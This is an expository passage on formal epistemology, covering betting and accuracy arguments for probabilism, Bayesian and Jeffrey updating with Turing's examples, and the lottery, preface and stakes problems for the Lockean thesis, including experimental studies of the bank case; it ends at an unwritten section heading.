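The price someone will pay for a bet may also misrepresent their confidence when the question is hard to test. Someone could be 90% confident that Neanderthals talked and still refuse to pay more than a few pence for a bet that pays £1 if they did, because they expect that nobody will ever be able to settle it. Hájek lists unverifiable propositions among the cases in which credence and betting price differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the loss in a Dutch book is sure only if people place and settle the bets.

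Changing the terms of the bet doesn't help much. If the bookmaker promises to pay once somebody *proves* that Neanderthals talked, the price will measure confidence that such a proof will turn up. Hájek describes a similar distortion. Suppose you think that if the CIA were spying on you, you would probably never know. Somebody offers you a bet that you will come to know it, with the bet called off unless the CIA really is spying. You would learn that the bet was on only by discovering the spying, and then you would have won. So you might pay a high price for the bet even though you think you would probably never find out.

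One reply is to keep a standard of comparison but drop the payment. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, 60 of them red, and somebody will draw one at random. If the researcher is more confident that Neanderthals talked than that the ball will be red, we suppose that more of the 100 balls are red, until the researcher is equally confident of both. If that happens at 80 red balls, the researcher's credence is 0.8, and nobody has had to find out anything about Neanderthals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a way to justify the rules that starts from such comparisons.

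Such comparisons can also reveal when someone's confidence breaks a rule of probability. Suppose 60 of 100 balls are red, and someone finds both rain and no rain exactly as probable as drawing a red ball. Their probabilities for rain and no rain then add up to 120%, when they should add up to 100%. If rain is as probable as drawing a red ball, no rain should be as probable as drawing one of the other 40.

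The method assumes that people can compare finely enough to arrive at one number. When they can't, a range of probabilities may describe their confidence better, as a later section explains. But the lottery seems to remove most of the objection from unsettled bets. That objection was about payment, and a person can be more confident of one thing than another without expecting to be paid for either.

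### The argument from accuracy

A second reply is to argue for the rules without appealing to bets. The philosopher James Joyce did this in 1998, starting from the idea that credences are better the closer they are to the truth. The ideal credence is 1 in a true proposition and 0 in a false one. One way to measure a credence's inaccuracy is to square its distance from the ideal. This measure is also the basis of the Brier score, which is used to grade forecasters.

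Take the credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation again.

- If the claim is true, the total squared error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.
- If the claim is false, it is (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.6)² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 whether the claim is true or false, so they are more accurate in both cases.

The reason can be seen on a graph with credence in the claim on one axis and credence in its negation on the other. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent the claim being true and being false, and the pairs of credences that add up to 1 lie on the straight line between them. The pair (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, and the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both ends. From a point already on the line, moving closer to one end means moving further from the other, so no alternative is better in both cases.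 The same reasoning works for larger sets of propositions.

This argument requires the claim to be true or false, but not that anyone can find out which. Without learning anything about Neanderthals, we can work out that credences of 0.6 in a claim about them and 0.6 in its negation are worse than 0.5 and 0.5. The argument is therefore a better basis than betting for applying the rules to hard-to-test questions.

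The argument's weak point is its choice of measure. If we add up the plain distances instead of their squares, the credences 0.6 and 0.6 have a total error of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, the same as 0.5 and 0.5, so the argument fails. Its defenders therefore need to reject plain distance, and they have a fairly good reason to. Someone with a credence of 0.7 would minimise their expected plain distance by moving to 1, without any new evidence, and a measure that people can improve their score on by exaggerating is a poor measure of accuracy. The mathematical result holds for squared error and for every other continuous measure under which people whose credences obey the rules of probability always expect their own credences to score best.

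Another objection is that the more accurate credences may fit the evidence badly. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine a trick coin with a known 0.7 chance of landing heads, and a person with credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Some pairs, such as 0.55 and 0.45, have a lower squared error however the coin lands, but none of them has a credence of 0.7 in heads. The obvious correction, to 0.7 and 0.3, is not among them because it would make the person less accurate if the coin landed tails. So the argument can show that a set of credences is faulty without showing how to repair it. That seems acceptable, since the repair can come from the evidence. If the chance of heads is 0.7, the chance of tails is 0.3, so a credence of 0.6 in tails never fit the evidence.

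The argument can also fail when a person's credences affect the facts. For example, a mind-reader who controls whether a claim is true could arrange things so that only someone whose credences break the rules of probability ends up accurate. This problem doesn't arise for whether Neanderthals talked, because nobody's confidence today can affect that.

### Consequences that people have not noticed

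The second rule requires complete confidence in every truth of logic, however hard it is to recognise, and stricter versions also include truths of mathematics. For example, 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, so under a stricter version everyone's credence that it is prime should be 0. But someone who has checked only that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 might sensibly be about 40% confident that it is prime. If they pay 40p for a bet that returns £1 if the number is prime, they are certain to lose their money. Someone who had a credence of 0 for no reason would avoid the loss but would be less reasonable than the person who checked.

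Hájek answers that the rules describe an ideal for someone who sees every logical consequence, not for human beings. This seems right, but it makes probabilism less demanding in practice. People can correct violations when they notice them, for instance when their credences in several rival explanations add up to more than 1. But we cannot expect people to notice every violation, and the rules are no use for deciding how confident to be in a theorem that no one has yet proved or refuted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Pettigrew has explored how the accuracy argument works for people who do not know all the logical facts.

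### Learning from evidence

The three rules cover credences at a single time. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, covers how to change them when evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a proposition is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 75% equals odds of 3:1.

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the proposition is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

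The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War codebreaking paper that the British authorities kept secret for decades, illustrates the rule with made-up figures about causes of death. Suppose that one man in five dies of heart failure, and that two thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of the others. Out of 300 men, 60 die of heart failure, 40 of them in bed. Of the other 240, 60 die in bed. So if we learn that a man died in bed, the odds that he died of heart failure are 40:60, a probability of 40%. Multiplying the old odds of 1:4 by the likelihood ratio, 2/3 ÷ 1/4 = 8/3, gives the same result, 2:3.

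The same steps apply to the Neanderthal hyoid, the throat bone from Kebara Cave. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. A researcher starts with odds of 1:1 that Neanderthals talked.
2. They judge that a bone with a modern inner structure is three times as probable if Neanderthals talked as if they did not. The odds become 3:1, or 75%.
3. They judge that a modern outward shape is twice as probable if Neanderthals talked. The odds become 6:1, or about 86%.

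How much the bone changes the odds that Neanderthals could speak depends on how probable the bone is if they could, relative to how probable it is if they could not. If a Neanderthal who could not speak would probably have had the same bone, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change.

Dutch books provide one argument for following Bayes' rule. Suppose that someone's credence in a claim, conditional on a certain test result, is 0.5, but that they will in fact raise it to 0.6 if they see that result. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through three bets that exploit this. The person sells a $1 bet on the claim for 50 cents, to be called off unless the result comes in. They also pay 2 cents for a bet that pays 10 cents if the result comes in. If it does not, they lose the 2 cents. If it does, they make 8 cents on the small bet, but they are now willing to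 buy back for 60 cents the bet they sold for 50. That loses them 10 cents, so they are again down 2 cents overall.

Accuracy arguments also support Bayes' rule. They generally concern a person who knows in advance what evidence might turn up, and they conclude that this person should *plan* to update by the rule. They give less guidance on evidence that nobody foresaw, which is common in research.

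### When two pieces of evidence overlap

The Neanderthal calculation above contains a mistake. As Turing explains, multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the theory is true and when it is false. Here both pieces come from one bone, and a bone that is modern on the inside is likely to be modern on the outside too, whether or not its owner could talk.

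In the second step, the researcher should therefore ask how probable the outward shape is *given the inner structure*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this probability is 96% if Neanderthals talked and 80% if they did not. The second ratio is then 1.2 instead of 2, so the odds rise from 3:1 to 3.6:1, a probability of 78% instead of 86%.

In the extreme case, the second piece of evidence just repeats the first. If two newspapers report the same measurement and a reader multiplies the odds by 3 for each, the odds reach 9:1, or 90%, when the correct figure is still 75%. Someone who counts overlapping evidence this way can become very confident from rather little evidence. Neanderthal DNA would be better evidence to combine with the bone, since it comes from other individuals and a different kind of analysis.

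Small overlaps may not matter. Turing admitted that treating successive letters of a coded message as independent was "not quite correct", but he did it because it made the calculation much easier and was close enough.

### How far certainty is

Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so it becomes addition if we use logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give the log-odds in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds.

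| Credence | Odds | Log-odds in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3:1 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 9:1 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 99:1 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 999:1 | 10.0 |

Turing used a smaller unit, the deciban, which is about a third of a bit. In his example, the fact that a man died in bed counts for 4.3 decibans in favour of heart failure. Learning that his father died of heart failure adds 3.8, and learning that his bedroom was on the ground floor adds 10. If we accept Turing's figures and treat the three facts as independent, they add up to 18.1 decibans. The starting odds of 1:4 are about −6 decibans, so the total is 12.1, or odds of about 16:1.

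On the percentage scale, 99% and 99.9% look almost the same. In log-odds they are 3.3 bits apart, so getting from 99% to 99.9% takes slightly more evidence than getting from 50% to 90%. People might well call claims at both levels "known", although the odds on one are about ten times the odds on the other.

Credences of 0 and 1 are not on this scale, because they would lie infinitely far along it. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can change either one. If a person's credence in a claim is 0, the odds are 0, and multiplying 0 by any likelihood ratio still gives 0. The same applies to a credence of 1, since the person's credence that the claim is false is then 0. This is a good reason to avoid both extremes for any claim that evidence could conceivably overturn.

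### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Bayes' rule partly conflicts with this advice because it assigns a credence of 1 to the evidence. Evidence is often doubtful, as the first reconstruction of the Neanderthal throat turned out to be. A researcher who had used Bayes' rule to update on its result could not later have lowered their credence in that result.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule. Let *q* be a person's new credence that the evidence is as it seems.

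new credence = (credence in the claim if the evidence is as it seems) × *q* + (credence in the claim if it is not) × (1 − *q*)

For example, suppose a blurred scan of the hyoid leaves the researcher only 80% confident that the inner structure is modern. Their credence that Neanderthals talked is 75% if the structure is modern and, let us suppose, 25% if it is not. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. If a better scan later reduces their confidence in the modern structure to 10%, the same calculation gives 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. When *q* is 1, the result is 75%, as under Bayes' rule.

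The rule assumes that the scan's only relevance to whether Neanderthals talked is what it reveals about the structure. It also takes *q* as given, so it doesn't determine how confident a blurred image should make someone. In a 2019 abstract on PhilArchive, Dmitri Gallow notes that both Jeffrey's rule and Bayes' have Dutch book theorems, but that these theorems need substantial assumptions about what evidence a person might receive.

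### Where the starting odds come from

The researcher in the example started from odds of 1:1, but the rules did not require this. Two colleagues who accept the combined ratio of 3.6 but start from odds of 1:4 and 4:1 will end up at 47% and 94% without breaking any rule. The first still thinks it slightly more likely that Neanderthals did not talk.

The starting credences, which Bayesians call priors, even determine whether people learn from experience. If someone sees a hundred ravens, all black, it seems they should become more confident that the next one will be black. But a person who began by treating each raven's colour as a separate toss of a fair coin can obey all the rules and remain only 50% confident about the next one.

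Bayesians disagree about which priors are acceptable. Subjective Bayesians accept any that obey the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be unbiased, which they usually take to mean spreading credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. But the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. "They talked" gets a probability of one half if the only alternative is that they did not, and one third if the alternatives are that they only signed or that they had no language.

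Strong evidence can make the choice of prior matter much less. Turing considers three coded messages that all have the letters V and G in the 17th and 18th places. He puts the prior probability that this is a rule of the cipher at about 1 in 5,000,000, and admits that part of this figure is "a complete guess". But if the letters were random, the chance of that pair appearing in all three messages would be 1 in 676³, or about 1 in 309 million. The odds in favour of the rule are therefore about 60:1. If the prior had been ten times lower, they would still be about 6:1.

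Turing adds that the calculation is partly fallacious because it compares only two theories. For instance, the rule might hold for only one day, or the two letters might stand for a common pair such as TH. A likelihood ratio cannot account for what he calls "other theories not yet suggested".

The evidence about Neanderthals is much weaker than Turing's three messages, so different starting odds will continue to produce different credences. Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting the likelihood ratio they assign to each piece of evidence separately from their own starting odds. Readers can then multiply their own starting odds by those ratios.

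## Whether belief is confidence above a threshold

A researcher who is 94% confident that Neanderthals talked may still have to give a museum a yes-or-no answer for a label. The simplest way to turn a degree of confidence into a yes or no is to choose a threshold and count any confidence at or above it as belief. "Believes" would then work like "tall", as a coarse description of where someone falls on a finer scale.

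Philosophers have made two claims of this kind, one about minds and one about rationality. The threshold view is that full belief just is credence above some level. The Lockean thesis is that one ought to believe a proposition exactly when one's rational credence in it is high enough. Richard Foley named the thesis after John Locke, whose *Essay* contains some remarks that suggest it. Silva (2024) explains in *The Lockean Thesis* that Foley saw the second claim as a consequence of the first. If believing something is just being confident enough of it, then a good reason to be that confident is a good reason to believe it.

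The threshold view is still a different claim from the Lockean thesis, because it concerns what people believe rather than what they ought to believe. Suppose a juror has a credence of 0.99 in a defendant's guilt but no good grounds for it. On the threshold view she believes that the defendant is guilty, but according to the Lockean thesis she ought not to. Jackson points out that someone could also accept the thesis while treating belief and credence as separate states of mind. People could then be 99% confident of something without believing it, though it would be irrational for them not to believe it if their confidence was rational.

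Defenders disagree about where the threshold lies. Most put it above 0.5. Jackson mentions one proposal of about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, and several philosophers have put it at 1. Any exact figure looks arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a credence of 0.95 should amount to belief and one of 0.94 should not. But the threshold could be vague, like the cut-off for "tall". The more serious objections apply wherever the threshold is, so 0.95 will do as an example.

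### The lottery

The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961, combines the Lockean thesis with closure, the principle that a person who rationally believes each of several propositions may rationally believe all of them together. Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one will win.

1. Your rational credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, and the same goes for every other ticket.
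2. Since 0.99 is above 0.95, the Lockean thesis requires you to believe of each ticket that it will lose.
3. By closure, you may believe that all 100 tickets will lose.
4. But you know that one ticket will win, so you ought to believe that they will not all lose.
5. Nobody can rationally believe both.

The conflict already arises at the sixth ticket. The chance that the first five tickets will all lose is 0.95, which just reaches the threshold. The chance that the first six will all lose is 0.94, so the thesis forbids believing that they will, even though closure permits it.

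A higher threshold doesn't help unless it is 1. If belief requires a credence of 0.999, a lottery with 10,000 tickets raises the same problem.

### The preface

One could reply that lottery tickets are a special case and that nobody should believe a particular ticket will lose. This reply is harder to defend for the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, because that paradox arises from ordinary research.

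Suppose a historian writes a book containing 300 independent claims and has checked each one well enough to justify a credence of 0.99 in it. According to the Lockean thesis, she ought to believe every one of them. By closure, she may believe that the whole book is correct. But the probability that all 300 claims are true is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.05. Her credence that the book contains at least one mistake should therefore be about 0.95, which is just above the threshold, so she ought to believe that there is a mistake. Authors often admit in their prefaces that their books probably contain mistakes.

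Real claims often rest on the same sources, so they tend to be right or wrong together. This makes it more probable that a whole book is correct than if its claims were independent, but for a long book the probability would rarely be close to 95%.

The historian can't easily avoid the problem by withholding belief from the individual claims. If careful checking doesn't entitle her to believe them, hardly anybody is entitled to believe anything about history.

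### The stolen phone

Both paradoxes depend on combining beliefs, but Lara Buchak's 2014 example, which Jackson quotes, involves only one belief. You leave a seminar room to get a drink, and when you return somebody has stolen your phone. Only Jake and Barbara were in the room. You hardly know them, but you know (let us suppose) that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones. The odds that Jake took it are therefore 10 to 1, so your credence that he did should be 10/11, or about 0.91. Yet Buchak and many others think you should not believe that Jake took it, because you have no evidence about him in particular. A court probably wouldn't convict him on the statistic either.

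A credence of 0.91 falls below a threshold of 0.95, but the statistic is invented and can be changed. If men were 100 times more likely than women to steal phones, the credence would be 0.99, and it would seem just as wrong to believe that Jake was the thief.

Suppose instead that men and women steal phones equally often, and that a passer-by who is right nine times out of ten reports seeing Jake take yours. Your credence should be 0.9, slightly lower than in Buchak's case, but believing that Jake did it seems more reasonable. So belief may depend on the kind of evidence as well as its strength. The philosopher Martin Smith suggests that the difference is whether an error would need explaining. If the passer-by is wrong, there must be some explanation, such as a lie or poor light, but if Barbara took the phone, the statistic about men is still correct and nothing about it needs explaining.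 A lottery ticket's winning needs no explanation either, since some ticket had to win.

Jackson lists two replies open to defenders of the Lockean thesis. The first is that bare statistics can justify belief. If 99% of the bulbs in a box work, few people would hesitate to believe that the one they picked works. Perhaps people hesitate about Jake because it is unfair to accuse a man of theft on the basis of his sex, and not because the evidence is too weak for belief. The second reply is that bare statistics do not justify such a high credence. This is less convincing, because in a fair lottery the credence of 0.99 comes only from the number of tickets, and it is hard to see what else the credence should be.

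### High confidence without belief

The paradoxes are mainly a problem for the Lockean thesis. Someone who holds only the threshold view could say that the historian has inconsistent beliefs, as people often do. In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, Williamson (2020) uses two examples to argue that no credence, however high, amounts to belief.

Lottie has one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery with a single winner. She is cautious and forms no belief about whether her ticket will lose. She does believe that its *chance* of losing is 0.9999, and she bets accordingly, so her credence that it will lose is 0.9999. Then her ticket wins. Williamson argues that Lottie was not mistaken about anything, because her belief about the chance was true. If her credence had amounted to a belief that the ticket would lose, she would have had a false belief, so it did not amount to one.

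Indira knows that somebody will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The chance that the first *n* tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows, so the chance that tails will come up at least once is exactly 1. Her credence that it will is also 1, but she too forms no belief about whether it will. Every toss lands heads, which is possible even though it had a probability of 0. According to Williamson, Indira was not mistaken about anything either.

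Indira has a good reason for her caution. Every exact sequence of heads and tails, including all heads, has a probability of 0. If she ruled out each outcome with a probability of 0, she would rule out every possible sequence, even though one has to occur.

Indira's case matters because some philosophers avoid the earlier problems by identifying belief with a credence of 1, since none of the credences about tickets, historical claims or Jake is that high. The view has other drawbacks. Jackson notes that it seems to leave no room for being more confident of one belief than of another, and to commit people to betting at extraordinary odds on everything they believe. Its defenders answer that a credence of 1 is not the same as certainty and has a looser connection with betting.

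A defender of the threshold view can answer that Lottie *was* mistaken. She had a credence of 0.9999 in something false, which is almost as inaccurate as a credence can be. If the threshold view is true, that credence was a false belief, though a reasonable one because it fitted her evidence. Denying that she was mistaken seems to assume that credence is not belief, which is what Williamson is trying to establish.

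Williamson also gives a more familiar example that is harder to answer this way. A juror may raise her estimate of the probability that the defendant is guilty as strong evidence comes in, but deliberately not form a belief until she has heard the closing arguments. Her restraint makes sense, and her credence does not capture it.

Another defence is that belief requires much less than philosophers suppose. In a 2016 paper that Williamson discusses, John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre point out that it is natural to say that Mary believes it's raining but isn't sure. A football fan asked at the start of a season which team they believe will win the league may name the favourite, even if they give it less than an even chance. If belief requires so little, Lottie surely believes that her ticket will lose.

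Williamson replies that "believe" often means something stronger. A preacher who urges a congregation to believe that Jesus can save them is asking them to do more than think it likely. Both sets of examples are convincing, so the word probably expresses more in some contexts than in others. A threshold seems to fit the fan's use quite well, but it fits less well with the preacher's, which is closer to full belief.

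A more permissive Lockean thesis, on which a high credence makes belief rational but not compulsory, could accommodate the cases of Lottie and Indira. Lottie may then believe that her ticket will lose, or not. But this version gives less guidance about what to believe, and it does not remove the lottery paradox. Someone who believes everything it permits will believe of each ticket that it will lose. By closure, they must then believe that every ticket will lose, even though they also believe that one will win.

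### Giving up closure

Kyburg, Foley and David Christensen keep the Lockean thesis and reject closure. On their view, the historian may believe each claim in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake.

The way risk accumulates supports them. Silva calculates that if 12 independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.28. Closure would allow someone who believed each claim to believe the combination too, although it is more than twice as likely to be false as true. Makinson's *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* also concludes that combining uncertain conclusions is unreliable and that inconsistent beliefs can be rational.

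If belief is confidence above a threshold, people can't freely reason from several beliefs at once. Suppose a detective has a credence of 0.96 that the thief came in through the window and a credence of 0.96 that only the gardener could have done so, and she treats the two claims as independent. Together they entail that the gardener is the thief, but the probability that both are true is only about 0.92. If the threshold is, say, 0.95 and she has no other evidence against the gardener, she may believe both premises and see that the conclusion follows, but still not be entitled to believe it.

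An argument can lose only a limited amount of probability this way, because the chance that at least one premise is false is never greater than the sum of the chances that each is false. Two premises at 0.99 therefore give their conclusion a probability of at least 0.98, which is still above the threshold. For this reason, Makinson treats combination as a "lossy" rule rather than discarding it.

Similar arithmetic limits the inconsistency. If a set of beliefs cannot all be true, at least one must be false, so their chances of being false add up to at least 1. With a threshold of 0.95, each belief has at most a 0.05 chance of being false, so an inconsistent set must have at least 20 members. People who follow the Lockean thesis with this threshold will therefore never believe both a proposition and its negation, or hold just ten beliefs that cannot all be true.

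These limits make the loss of closure fairly easy to accept. Short arguments from well-supported premises still work, and it seems right to be wary of a long argument in which every step is slightly doubtful. But as Silva notes, rejecting closure doesn't solve the problem of merely statistical evidence. The Jake example involves only one belief, so the problem there can't come from combining beliefs.

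### Keeping half of the thesis

According to the Lockean thesis, high credence is both necessary and sufficient for rational belief. Philosophers who want to keep closure can try rejecting either the necessity claim or the sufficiency claim.

| | Lottery | Preface | Stolen phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High credence is necessary but not sufficient | Nobody has to believe that a ticket will lose | If she believes each claim, closure permits belief in the whole book, but a credence of 0.05 rules it out | Nobody has to believe that Jake is the thief |
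| High credence is sufficient but not necessary | You must still believe of each ticket that it will lose | She may believe the whole book at a credence of 0.05 | With a strong enough statistic, you must believe that Jake is the thief |

Jackson reports that the second version can solve the preface paradox, but Silva's derivation suggests that it does so only in part. The historian's credence that the book contains a mistake is about 0.95, so if high credence is sufficient for belief, she ought to believe that it contains one. But closure permits her to believe that it contains none, so she still ends up with contradictory beliefs. The second version also does nothing to solve the other two problems.

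The first version does better. It handles the lottery and phone cases, and it keeps the plausible idea that nobody should believe something they think improbable. But it needs something further to determine which high credences warrant belief, and it still conflicts with closure in the book case. Someone who accepts it might therefore have to restrict closure anyway.

### Measuring the threshold

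Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, build on Foley's approach and use the paradoxes to work out how belief relates to credence. A simple version of this is to ask people about lotteries of different sizes. If someone believes that a given ticket will lose when there are 20 tickets, but not when there are 19, their threshold is between 18/19 and 19/20, or roughly 0.95.

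The preface paradox can be used to check this figure. A person with a threshold of 0.95 should believe the conjunction of five independent claims if each has a credence of 0.99, but not the conjunction of six. If the same person readily believes the conjunction of 20 such claims, which has a credence of about 0.82, then no single threshold describes what they believe.

With this method, we could infer the threshold from people's judgments instead of choosing an arbitrary number. But the method works only for people who believe that tickets in large enough lotteries will lose. Someone like Lottie, who never believes this however many tickets there are, has no threshold below 1 to measure. The method also cannot explain why two equal credences, one based on a statistic and the other on a witness, should differ in whether they warrant belief.

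### Requiring confidence to be stable

Hannes Leitgeb has tried to keep both closure and a connection between belief and high credence. The slides *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* set out the problem such a theory must solve: belief does not require certainty, but closure counts against a simple credence threshold below 1.

Leitgeb answers that rational belief requires a *stably* high credence. In the basic version, a proposition is stable if its probability would stay above one half whatever the person learned that was compatible with it. A person believes exactly what follows from one stable proposition, the strongest thing they believe, so closure holds automatically.

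In the lottery, your credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99. If you learned that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, which is compatible with ticket 1 losing, your credence would fall to 0.5. So the proposition is not stable, and you should not believe it. Believing all 300 claims in the book together would mean believing something with a probability of 0.05, which is neither high nor stable.

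But the result depends on which possibilities a person distinguishes. If you ask only whether ticket 1 will win or lose, and do not divide "lose" into the 99 other possible winners, then the only thing you could learn that would count against losing is that the ticket wins. Your credence of 0.99 is then stable, and you may believe that the ticket will lose. Similarly, the historian may believe any one of her claims when she considers it alone. Two people with the same evidence and the same credence in a proposition can therefore differ in whether they ought to believe it if they are asking different questions.

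Distinguishing more possibilities also makes belief harder. You may have excellent reason to believe that your car is parked outside. But if you learned that a reliable neighbour had reported it missing, your credence might fall below one half, even though the car could still be there. Someone who considered every possible piece of misleading evidence could believe very little. Leitgeb's theory keeps closure, but people then have to limit the possibilities they consider.

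### A threshold that moves with the stakes

Another response is that the threshold depends on how much it matters to be right. In decisions about what to do, it clearly does. Suppose that Bob wants to pay a cheque into his bank on a Friday afternoon and finds a long queue. He can wait now, or drive home and come back on Saturday, when the bank will probably be open. Let *p* be his credence that it will be open. Compared with waiting, driving home gains him something if the bank is open and loses him something if it is closed. On average, driving home is better when

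*p* × gain > (1 − *p*) × loss.

Adding *p* × loss to both sides gives *p* × (gain + loss) > loss, so the condition is

*p* > loss ÷ (loss + gain).

Suppose avoiding the queue is worth £10 to Bob. If finding the bank closed would cost him £90 in time and trouble, he should drive home only if *p* is above 90/100, or 0.9. If he has bills to pay and an empty account, so that a missed deposit would cost him £9,990, the threshold is 9,990/10,000, or 0.999. With a credence of 0.95, he should drive home in the first case and queue in the second.

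One can accept all this without accepting that the threshold for *belief* moves too. If it does, Bob believes in the first case that the bank will be open but doesn't believe it in the second, although his evidence is the same. He could also stop believing it when he hears about the bills, even though he has learned nothing about the bank's opening hours. And if he faced both decisions at once, with a small cheque of his own and a large one for a friend, he would both believe and not believe that the bank will be open, which would be strange. It seems simpler to say that his credence stays at 0.95, which is enough for one decision but not for the other.

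Letting the threshold vary with the stakes doesn't solve the lottery paradox by itself either. However high the stakes, if the threshold is below 1, some lottery is large enough that each ticket's probability of losing exceeds it. Lottie can also decline to believe that her ticket will lose even when nothing is at stake.

Williamson gives the stakes a role in belief without tying belief to credence. On his account, believing something involves being disposed to rely on it as a premise when deciding what to do, and people are less willing to rely on a proposition when more is at stake. There may be few propositions, if any, that a person would rely on however high the stakes. But Lottie may be unwilling to rely on the premise that her ticket will lose, however low the stakes, because she can instead rely on the premise that it has a 0.9999 chance of losing.

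### Do the stakes affect knowledge?

Some philosophers think the stakes also affect who *knows* what. Their best-known example resembles Bob's. Bob remembers that the bank was open on a recent Saturday and says he knows it will be open tomorrow. Many philosophers judge that he is right when little depends on the cheque, but that the same words are false when a missed deposit would leave him in serious trouble, even though his memory is just as good and the bank will be open.

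Contextualists explain this by holding that the meaning of "know" varies with the speaker's situation, so that applying the word correctly takes more evidence in some conversations than in others. Interest-relative invariantists hold that the meaning stays the same, but that whether someone knows depends partly on what is at stake for that person. Classical invariantists agree that the meaning stays the same, but hold that the stakes matter only indirectly, for instance by making Bob less likely to believe that the bank will be open. Each view is compatible with absolutism, since the requirement for knowing can vary from case to case while a person still either meets it or does not.

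Rose, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, tested whether people outside philosophy share these judgments. They gave each of 4,504 people, at nineteen sites in fifteen countries, one of two versions of the story. In one, it did not matter much when Bob deposited the money. In the other, an important cheque would bounce unless he deposited it before Monday. In both, Bob said he knew the bank would be open, and in the story it would be.

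The researchers first asked how important the deposit was, and analysed the answers of the 3,530 people who got this right. They then asked whether Bob's statement was true. Because people sometimes answer such questions from a character's point of view, the researchers also asked whether Bob knew the bank would be open or only thought he knew.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's statement that he knows is true | 85% | 82% |
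| Bob knows, and does not just think he knows | 63% | 58% |

Both differences are statistically significant but very small. On the first question, Spain, the United Kingdom and Japan were the only individual countries with a significant effect, and it was small in all three. Switching to the second question lowered the figures by more than 20 points, a much larger effect than changing the stakes had. Rose and colleagues conclude that the bank case gives little support to contextualism or interest-relative invariantism, at least as accounts of how people ordinarily talk.

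Other experiments have found larger effects by asking how much evidence someone needs in order to know something. In one by Ángel Pinillos, people said how many times a student would have to proofread an essay before he knew that it contained no typos. The median answer was two when typos hardly mattered and five when they mattered a great deal. Rose and colleagues object that the effect persists when "knows" is replaced by "believes", "guesses" or even "hopes", so it may concern how often the student *has to* check and have little to do with knowledge. But *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) confirms that the type of question matters. In 17 populations across 11 countries, the stakes had no detectable effect when the story fixed the evidence, but did when people had to say how much evidence was needed.

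Experiments on whether people withdraw a claim to know pose a more direct challenge. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, repeated a 2021 study by Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou. Participants imagined telling a colleague, Peter, "I know the bank will be open tomorrow", and then getting a phone call about either a sick child and the evening's chores, a bill that made the deposit extremely important, or a sign suggesting that the bank no longer opened on Saturdays. They then chose whether to stand by their claim. In another version, Peter was the one who remembered the bank being open, and the claim was that *he* knew.

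| Share who withdrew the claim | Neutral call | Higher stakes | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinges and Zakkou's study | 9.8% | 48% | 96.1% |
| Shurakov's repetition | 7% | 53% | 95% |
| Claim about Peter | 11% | 61% | 94% |
| Only people who had chosen to claim knowledge | 6% | 43% | 95% |

Some participants might never have agreed that one visit three weeks earlier was enough for knowledge. In a second experiment, shown in the last row, Shurakov therefore first asked participants whether they knew, and 53 of the 450 declined to say that they did. Among the rest, the stakes still had a large effect.

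These results are a problem for the claim that the stakes make no difference to how people use "know". It is less clear whether they show when people think a claim to know is *true*. If a colleague asks whether you stand by your claim just after you learn that a closed bank would be a disaster, the question sounds like a request for a guarantee. You could refuse without thinking your earlier claim was false. Shurakov argues that Dinges and Zakkou's results already count against explanations based on what speakers merely imply. But the participants chose only between "I do" and "I don't", and someone could choose "I don't" either because they thought the earlier claim was false or because they were unwilling to guarantee it.

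The claims about Peter help to separate the theories. If high stakes made people stop knowing by making them stop believing, that could explain why participants withdrew claims about themselves. But the bill was the participant's problem, not Peter's, so it should not have changed what Peter believed or whether he knew. Most participants still withdrew the claim about him. Contextualism predicts this, since on that view the speaker's situation sets the standard. Defenders of the other views could reply that people who have begun to doubt whether the bank will be open tend to project their doubts onto Peter. Shurakov's experiments did not test for that, since they did not include participants whose evidence was so much better than Peter's that they had no doubts to project.

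## Whether degrees of confidence can replace yes-or-no belief

Attempts to derive full belief from credence face problems with the lottery paradox, the preface paradox or statistical evidence. One response is to give up the derivation and use credence alone, because if people can say how confident they are, perhaps they do not also need to say what they believe or know.

### The case for replacement

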